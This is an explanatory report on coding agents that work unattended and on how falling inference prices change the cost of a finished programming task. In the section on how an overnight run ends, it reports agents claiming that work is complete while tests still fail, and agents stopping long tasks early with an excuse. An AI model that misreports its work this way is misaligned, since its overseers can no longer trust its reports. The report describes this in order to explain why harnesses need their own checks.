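# Cheap inference and coding agents that work unattended for hours or days

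## How a coding agent works through a job on its own

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it has finished a programming job. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Programmers began by watching such agents closely and approving each command. Now some also leave them to work overnight, run several at once, and restart them when they fail. Falling prices make this easier to afford, but how much working software the extra spending produces depends heavily on the job.

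### The parts of an agent

Language models work on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one query through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first turns the query into tokens, each a number that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in the whole sequence and produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Providers charge for it by the token, usually more for output than for input. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

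A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, counting both input and output. In Codex, each query also stands alone, so it has to include whatever the model needs from earlier in the job.

A model produces only text, so it needs ordinary software around it, called the harness, to act. To open a file or run a command, the model outputs a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its settings. The harness carries out the request, manages the context, and controls when the model continues or stops. The model and harness together make up the agent.

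The last part is the verifier, which decides whether the agent has succeeded. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Code suits agents unusually well because tests can automate much of this checking, and the agent can use the results to correct itself. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives both reasons, but adds that human review remains crucial for checking that a solution fits the wider system.

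### One overnight job

Suppose, as an invented example of a common type of job, that a laboratory has a small module that converts between calendar systems. It is written in an old dialect of Fortran and has 40 tests. A programmer wants the same module in Rust, a modern language. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) lists this sort of conversion between languages among the tasks that suit long unattended runs, because the scope is definite and success is easy to recognize. At six in the evening, the programmer tells the agent to port the module, leave the tests alone, and continue until all 40 pass.

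The harness puts together the first prompt. Bolin writes that in Codex this contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and finally the programmer's message. The model's first output is a tool call to list the files. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The next tool call opens the Fortran source, and the harness adds its text to the prompt too.

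After some reading, the model writes a first version in Rust, and the harness saves it. The next call runs the tests. The code does not compile, and the compiler's error message goes into the context. Two corrections later, it compiles and 31 tests pass. The nine failure messages show dates off by one day at the end of a month, so the model proposes a change to the month-end rule. The harness applies it, the tests run again, and 38 pass. Unlike in a single long answer, each new proposal in the loop can draw on what the last one did, which Anthropic describes as gaining "ground truth" from the environment at each step.

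In the basic loop, the run ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call, whether or not the job is finished. The model may report that a port is complete while two tests still fail. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, observes that models asked whether they are done say yes more often than they should. Anthropic reports that current models sometimes complete part of a long task and then find an excuse to stop. An unattended harness therefore needs other stopping rules. It can run the tests itself and send the agent back to work if any fail. It also needs a limit on steps, time or money, because the agent would otherwise work all night on a task beyond its ability. In Anthropic's example, the harness sends the agent back up to 20 times, stopping sooner if its numerical program is accurate to 0.1%.

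An unattended run can also stall while the agent waits for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. Willison considers this the key to getting the most from these tools, but also dangerous, because an agent free to run any command can delete files, leak passwords or let an attacker use the machine as a base for other attacks. To limit the damage, Willison prefers to run such an agent on someone else's computer, for instance in an online workspace from GitHub. Willison also thinks most people can reasonably take the risk of running the agent on their own machine in a sandbox, which restricts the files, secrets and network connections it can reach. Users appear to trust agents more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than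 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750.

The loop can make long jobs disproportionately expensive because every query includes the history so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the queries add up to about 10 million. After 200 steps they add up to about 40 million, so doubling the steps quadruples the input. Providers reduce the repeated work with prompt caching, which stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuses it. Bolin notes that when caching succeeds, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. Caching doesn't shorten the history, which still has to fit in the context window. When the history grows past a set size, Codex replaces it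 with a shorter version and continues from there.

Suppose all 40 tests pass by midnight and the harness stops. The port looks finished in the morning, but if no test covers 29 February, the new module can get leap years wrong and still pass. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts is a false positive. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) argues that false positives explain many stories of agents that work reliably for days. Where Gorman was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, the agents had not done the work reliably. Gorman used mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. This usually revealed a high chance that the code was broken without its owners knowing. Gorman came across these cases rather than sampling them, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But a test suite that misses planted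 faults will miss real ones too, and running the agent for longer does not improve the tests.

### Three ways to spend more inference

Suppose the agent reaches its step limit overnight with only 38 tests passing. The programmer can then use more inference on the job in three ways.

The simplest option is to make the attempt longer by raising the limit and letting the same run continue. The agent keeps its files and as much of its history as fits in the context window. This suits work in which each part depends on the one before. Anthropic's guide to scientific work describes a program that Claude built over a few days, with several restarts, to predict the afterglow of the Big Bang. An error in an early stage of the calculation affects everything after it, so debugging means tracing the fault back through the stages, a job best done by one agent working in sequence. But the agent also continues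 from its earlier mistakes. If the port's basic design is wrong, the agent may spend the next hundred steps patching it.

Alternatively, the programmer can start eight agents at once from the original files, have them work independently, and keep a version that passes. An attempt here means one complete run from a fresh start. Attempts at the same task differ because a model draws each token from a range of likely ones, and a small early difference can lead to a different design. Eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one but take hardly any longer, and they need a verifier that can pick out the good one. Dividing one job among many agents is different from making several attempts at it. In another project that Anthropic's guide describes, a team of Claude agents working in parallel wrote a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. The sessions built on one another, so the whole project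 counts as one very large attempt.

The programmer can instead try again and tell the new agent what went wrong. The new agent starts with an empty context but reads notes from earlier runs. Anthropic recommends a progress file and considers its list of failed approaches the most important part, because later sessions otherwise try the same approaches again. A typical entry names the numerical method that failed, the reason, and the method that replaced it. A good note saves hours, but the retries are no longer independent, so a wrong diagnosis can mislead every run that reads it.

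In practice, people combine these methods. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) wraps existing agents in an outer loop of planning, coding and testing, and each round starts from the software and records of the previous one. After three rounds, the agents with the outer loop scored on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than the same agents without it. Some of that gain may come from the additional inference alone.

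### Counting successes

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, on average. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Suppose an agent makes four independent attempts at each of ten tasks. On three tasks all four attempts succeed, on another four tasks two attempts succeed, and on the last three tasks every attempt fails. That makes 20 successes in 40 attempts, so pass@1 is 50%. At least one attempt succeeded on seven of the ten tasks, so pass@4 is 70%.

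An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of the ten tasks would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts at each task it would solve about 94% of them on average. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

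More attempts help with the mixed third, but not with tasks that a given model and harness have no chance of solving. The fraction of such tasks, the never-solved share, is hard to measure because repeated failures do not prove that success is impossible. METR's procedure calls for six runs per task. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task would fail all six about half the time, and the task would then look impossible.

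METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if an agent succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, or at some other stated rate. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent with a short time horizon can run all night and still fail.

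### From completions to runs of several days

Programmers first used language models to complete code. The model suggested the next few lines, and the programmer kept or discarded them. Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool in April, and programmers began supervising agents that ran commands in short sessions. Osmani recounts that by that autumn Anthropic was reporting more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a February 2026 experiment in which Choi had an agent build a design tool from an empty folder. The agent ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, which Choi judged testable but not ready for production. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.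 *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, describes an eight-day run at Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other agents and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop.

Companies publicize runs like these because they succeeded, and uninterrupted work in everyday use was much shorter in early 2026. Anthropic found that the median stretch in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from a cutoff of under 25 minutes three months before. Use has grown quickly since. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the growth among OpenAI's researchers from the value of their usage at public prices. Individuals have also set up agents to work unattended. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five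 Months*, has a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to fix and extend eight projects, but still reviews every change before merging it. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, runs between five and ten agents in parallel and delegates a task fully only when its stopping conditions are clear.

How often agents succeed at delegated work depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. The heaviest users at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. A lower price per token would let them make more attempts at the failed tasks for the same money. Agents would complete some of those tasks on a second or tenth attempt,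 but on others they would fail every time or produce code that only looks right.

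## How fast the price of a given level of performance falls

When people say that inference is getting cheaper, they may mean any of three prices. The price per token is what a provider charges for a particular model, and for most models it stays the same after launch. The price of a fixed score is the cost of reaching a set result on a benchmark (a standard test) with whichever model does it most cheaply, and by most estimates it falls several-fold each year. The price of the best model is the cost of always using the strongest one available, and on the same benchmark it rose each year, at least until late 2025.

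### Prices per token

Once a model is on sale, its price rarely changes. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded daily prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. Of 421 paid models, 76% kept the same price from 22 August to 19 November 2026. About 97% of the changes were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so several sellers can offer the same model at different prices. Only 6% of closed models changed price. In November 2026, prices rose almost as often as they fell, with 123 increases and 129 cuts (overfeed.news, *OpenRouter in November 2026*, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

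Lower prices therefore come mainly with new models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) lists a series of lower-priced models released between June and September 2026, along with two unusual price cuts to existing models. The table adds the main changes since then.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Old price, input / output per million tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
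| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| 16 November | GPT-5.6 Sol rises on OpenRouter | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22 |
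| 1 December | Google raises Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |

Google's increase was the largest among leading models. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had labeled the launch prices as temporary from the start. Google also plans to double the prices of two smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.6 Flash, on 1 January 2027, according to a Japanese price tracker, oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, canceled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 in August and made the launch price permanent. Anyone comparing prices in a model's first weeks can therefore mistake a promotion for a lasting fall.

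Some of the increases may not last either. *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's price rose on the same day as that of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that had a much steeper increase, with its input price going from $0.03 to $0.075. But about half of that month's price changes on OpenRouter returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days.

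The average price that customers pay also depends on which models they choose. It fell 39% between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Since price cuts and increases on OpenRouter nearly balanced in November, most of that fall probably came from customers moving to cheaper models. EconoTimes reports higher use of two such models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Customers who kept the same model may have paid the same for a given job as they did a month earlier.

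### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how much cheaper the same result has become by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and multiplied the token counts by the lowest prices in archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025.

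The cost of reaching a given level of performance depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Suppose an old model answers a set of questions with 1 million output tokens at $10 per million, and a new one needs 3 million at $5 per million. The token price has halved, but answering the questions now costs $15 instead of $10.

For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. They fitted the rest to an equation of this form:

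log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The b term accounts for higher scores costing more, so c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. With natural logarithms, if c is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

That result was for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the price fell 11.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the trend as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Their estimate is least certain for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like a coding agent's work, in which models fix real faults in software projects. There they found a 4.7-fold yearly fall from only 13 data points, with a 90% interval from a price rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall.

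The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Scores that only the newest models can reach start out expensive, so their price has a long way to fall, while cheap models have been reaching the low scores for years.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms, by which they meant every technical improvement apart from hardware, including better training data. They looked only at open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of running them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. Cheaper chips accounted for a factor of about 1.4, which left a roughly threefold yearly fall from algorithms. That estimate depends on leaving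 out models that an earlier model had already beaten. With all open-weight models included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's own March 2025 estimate had a far wider range, from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes it as the drop in price *per token* at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the market's first year (when prices may have fallen unusually fast), and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

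Some estimates that count tokens still show a fast fall, though. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That is a 64-fold fall per year, although other ways of fitting the same data give about 30-fold to 150-fold. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and a later open-weight model matched its score for $0.0014. Costs fell at a similar rate over a shorter period on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises. Both calculations track the cost of each score from the month a model first reached it. Often only an expensive new model can reach the score at that point, and the cost falls steeply once smaller models catch up. The cost of a task that cheap models have been able to do for a year will probably fall much more slowly.

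At the other extreme, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, so both fell less than twofold per year. The tiers are based on price and don't adjust for model quality, so these rates miss how much better a cheap model of 2026 is than a cheap model of 2023.

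Zhu adjusts for quality, but across the whole market rather than only for the cheapest models. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then measured how much more a stronger model cost than a weaker one on sale at the same time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, while the gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a quality-adjusted fall of 0.51, or about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

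This fall is small partly because a stronger model did not cost much more than a weaker one. In Zhu's main estimate, one standard deviation of extra capability added only about 75% to the price, so a large improvement counts as a modest saving. Zhu's average also gives an obscure model the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with known usage in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about sevenfold in a year with equal weights, and about 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by the tokens people bought. The result also depends on the period covered, because Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026 and ends just before the price cuts of that summer and autumn. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to October 2026, found a faster quality-adjusted fall of about 70% a year. That fall also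 came from new models and not from price cuts.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate tracks the lowest cost of completing tasks since 2023 across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own figures do not establish that the cost per task has fallen, but they are too limited to refute Epoch AI's estimate. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record for low cost, and they apply token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month.

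| Estimate | What stays the same | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Score, at the price per token | 2023–2025 | 9 to 900-fold |
| WeirdML results | Score, at the cost per task | 2023–2025 | about 64-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completed tasks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, at the cost of the whole test | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10-fold |
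| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, at list prices | 2024–2026 | about 3.3-fold |
| Du, cheapest tier | Price band only | 2020–2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Capability, at average list prices | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

The most relevant estimates for someone who has a particular task and is willing to switch models are those that count all the tokens used and follow the cheapest adequate model. They suggest that the price falls 5-fold to 13-fold a year, and faster for results that have only recently become possible.

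### What makes the same result cheaper

Better chips lower the cost of each calculation. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that a fixed amount of computing gets about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, better chips alone would take about two years to halve the cost of inference, so most of the fall must have other causes. Chip prices can also rise for a while. In November 2026, as average model prices dropped, the monthly cost of renting Nvidia's B200 chip rose 10.9%, EconoTimes reports. Newer chips seem to have improved more for agents than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

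Getting the same answer from a smaller model saves more money. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and the calculation needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. In distillation, a developer has a large model solve many problems, then trains a small model to imitate the written solutions. The small model could not have produced those solutions itself, and after training it runs at a fraction of the large model's cost. Developers can also build a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Du gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, cutting the calculation per token about 18-fold.

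Newer models can also reach an answer in fewer tokens. Many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for all of it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

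A new model can also use more tokens per task than the one before it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

Providers can also make each token cheaper to produce without changing the model's answers. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. With batching, the chip fetches them once and computes the next token for many users together. The cost per token falls as the batches grow, so busy providers have an advantage. Google charges half its standard price for batch jobs, which customers let it run when it chooses.

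Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single run. Normally, the large model has to run once for every token. If the draft model guesses four tokens and the first three pass, the large model keeps those three and supplies the fourth itself, so one run yields four tokens instead of one. Wrong guesses waste some computation, and the method works best on predictable text, which includes much code. This happens on the provider's machines and doesn't involve the harness. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, attributes a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency to better speculative decoding.

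Prompt caching matters most for agents, because every step sends the whole history again. Providers charge a low price to reread the stored part, and in 2026 they lowered it further. Fable 5.1 kept the input and output prices of Fable 5, but the price of cached input fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents, assuming that rereading the cache accounts for 96 to 99% of the spending.

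That share looks too high for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports price cuts of 60% for cached input and 20% for everything else, and estimates a total saving of 40% on typical work. If cached input made up a share s of the old bill, the new prices alone would save 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s), which is 40% when s is one half. If part of the saving comes from Opus 5.5 using fewer tokens, s is less than half. Cached input may well make up a larger share of the bill for a long agent run, but the saving depends on the job.

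These improvements all lower the provider's costs, but how much of the saving reaches the customer depends on competition. Luna's 80% price cut is an example. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the new prices to greater efficiency and says that rewriting low-level software cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Combined with the 15% gain from speculative decoding, that would lower the cost by about 30%. The rest of the price cut must come from other savings or a smaller profit margin. OpenAI had reason to accept a smaller margin, since cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put it under pressure, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task.

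Something similar happened in 2024. Du finds that the price trend changed around May, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's level of performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Thinner margins can lower the price only until it is close to the cost of running the model. After that, further falls have to come from improvements in chips, models or software.

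### The price of the best model

The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Both can happen because better results took so much more inference. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, compared with much less on the other two benchmarks.

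Du likewise finds no clear trend in flagship prices, but the method could hardly show a large fall. A model counts as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model released at $4 is placed in the middle tier and doesn't lower the flagship average. Du also finds that models that reason at length before answering cost far more than others in most quarters. That premium did not always reflect higher costs for the provider. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, its first reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1.

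By autumn 2026 the token prices of the strongest models were falling too, though more slowly than the prices of the models just below them. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 for input and $50 for output in September, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less. Cheaper equivalents were also appearing within weeks. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, matches it on most work at 40% of both prices. GPT-6.1 Sol appeared less than four weeks after Astra at a fifth of the price, and Woolf found its performance comparable. These comparisons come from a seller and a single user, and Opus 5.5 and Sol may still fall short on the hardest jobs.

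How fast prices fall matters to a disagreement about whether expensive inference will hold AI back. Toby Ord, a philosopher, has argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by having them produce longer outputs, so users have to pay for the improvement again on every job. Epoch AI accepts that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot, but argues that the high price is temporary. Suppose the first agent that can do a certain job costs $50,000 to run. If the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job still costs $2,000 after two years, and at Zhu's rate of 40% a year it costs $18,000. Epoch AI's argument holds at any of these rates, but at Zhu's a user might wait about nine years for the price to reach $500. The argument also applies only to a fixed job, because someone who always wants the newest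 ability keeps paying the initial price.

### From benchmark scores to coding work

The fastest estimates all rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, doing better on tests than on unfamiliar work. A small model trained on thousands of worked solutions to textbook exercises may match a large one on similar exercises but fail on an old program with undocumented rules. In that case, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen further than the price of producing usable software.

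Zhu's data give some idea of how large this error could be. Models can score well on a benchmark because its questions have leaked into their training data. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check, six showed a pattern consistent with this. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to about 29%, or from 59% to 32% with another way of handling uncertainty in the scores. A quality-adjusted price depends on how much better one model is than another, and the benchmarks agreed much less on that than on which models were better.

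Epoch AI thinks that a model below a certain number of parameters is probably too small for strong general work as an agent, however its developer trains it. Nobody has established what that number is. If a job needs a model above that size, distillation will eventually stop lowering the price, and further savings will have to come from cheaper chips and more efficient software. Price falls on short question-and-answer tests would then be a poor guide to the future cost of an overnight coding run.

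Programmers seldom stay with a fixed level of performance for long. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks, mostly to newer models. They saw no such decline in translation. Translators can apparently keep a model that is good enough and wait for a cheaper equivalent, while programmers tend to spend the savings on a stronger model.

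## What a finished task costs

Bills can rise while token prices fall, because people use more tokens. Usage increases most when people switch from asking a model questions to giving it whole jobs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models from 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Even if prices fell 13-fold a year, they would take almost three years to offset that increase. Spending rises less than token use, because most of the extra tokens are earlier text that the agent rereads, which is billed at a discount.

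Everyday sessions are large too. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that contained 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, or about 58 calls and 7.3 million tokens per session. Users typed only a small share of those tokens. Each of their occasional messages set off a loop of calls, with nearly one tool run per call.

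### The input bill of a long run

At every step, the agent sends the model its whole history again. Suppose the first query contains S tokens and each step adds a more. The second query then contains S + a tokens, the third S + 2a, and so on. Over n steps, the model reads:

total input = n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and adds 2,000 tokens per step, reads 43.8 million input tokens over 200 steps because it rereads the earlier text at every step. The starting text accounts for 4 million of these tokens and the added text for 39.8 million. At an illustrative price of $3 per million, the input costs about $131, although the last query is only 418,000 tokens long.

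If rereading cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill drops to about $14. The programmer pays full price only the first time the model reads each token, which comes to $1.25 for 418,000 tokens. The other 43.4 million tokens cost $0.30 per million, for a total of $13. Some providers charge extra for storing text in the cache, but here that would add only cents.

Output adds little to this bill. If the model itself writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, 200 steps produce 100,000 output tokens, which cost $1.50 at $15 per million. The model then reads about 440 tokens for every one it writes, which is a realistic ratio. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Bai and colleagues found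 that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest expense at every stage, even though an output token costs dozens of times as much as a cached one. The cost of individual steps jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long scripts.

Caching makes a long run cheaper but hardly changes how the bill grows, because the customer still pays for every reread. In the example, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the input cost 3.7-fold without caching and 3.4-fold with it.

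Shortening the history does change the growth. Splitting a 200-step run into two runs of 100 steps would cut the tokens read from 43.8 million to 23.8 million, if the second run could start from a summary no longer than the original prompt. But the agent may need something the summary left out. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to find the missing text.

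### Paying for failed attempts

Failed attempts cost money too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore measure the expected cost of getting one correct solution. Let c be the average cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. The programmer pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the programmer faces the same expected cost again. The expected cost V is therefore c + (1 − p)V, which rearranges to:

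cost per success = c / p

If an attempt costs $14, a finished task costs $28 on average at a success rate of 50%, and $140 at 10%. If the agent has no chance of success, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues use the cost of hiring an expert in that case, since a person will have to do the work.

The formula applies to one task, with the same chance of success on every attempt and a free verifier that makes no mistakes. Using a benchmark's average success rate for p can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attempt costs $4 and pass@1 is 50%. If the agent has a 50% chance on every task, each finished task costs $8 on average. But if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, a programmer who gives up after five attempts pays $4 for each solved task and $20 for each unsolved one, or $24 per finished task.

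If each attempt at a task has the same known chance of success, limiting the number of attempts doesn't change the average cost per success. With a 50% chance and at most two attempts, the agent makes 1.5 attempts on average and succeeds 75% of the time. That is two attempts per success, the same as with no limit. The limit matters because programmers rarely know the chance in advance, and some of their tasks will have no chance of success.

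Trying an agent once before giving the job to a person costs c + (1 − p)H on average, where c is the cost of the attempt, p is its chance of success, and H is what the person would charge. This is less than H whenever p is greater than c/H. If checking the result is free, a $14 attempt at a job that would cost $240 in wages is worth making when it has more than about a 6% chance of success.

### When the cheaper model costs more

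A model with a lower token price can cost more to use because it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what eight models cost on nine sets of questions. In 22% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but answering all the questions cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2, because Gemini wrote far more reasoning before its answers. On one competition problem that both models solved, Gemini used more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning, about 25 times as many as GPT-5.2.

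Models differ in the same way when they work as agents rather than answer single questions. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, so it was not caused by some models persisting with harder problems. Kimi K2 used the most tokens of the eight and solved the fewest tasks.

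A cheap model may fail more often. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a strong one costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. The weak model costs $5 per success and the strong one $6.25. If the weak model's success rate were 10%, its cost per success would be $10. If attempts are the only cost, the weak model is more expensive per success only when its success rate is lower by a larger factor than its price.

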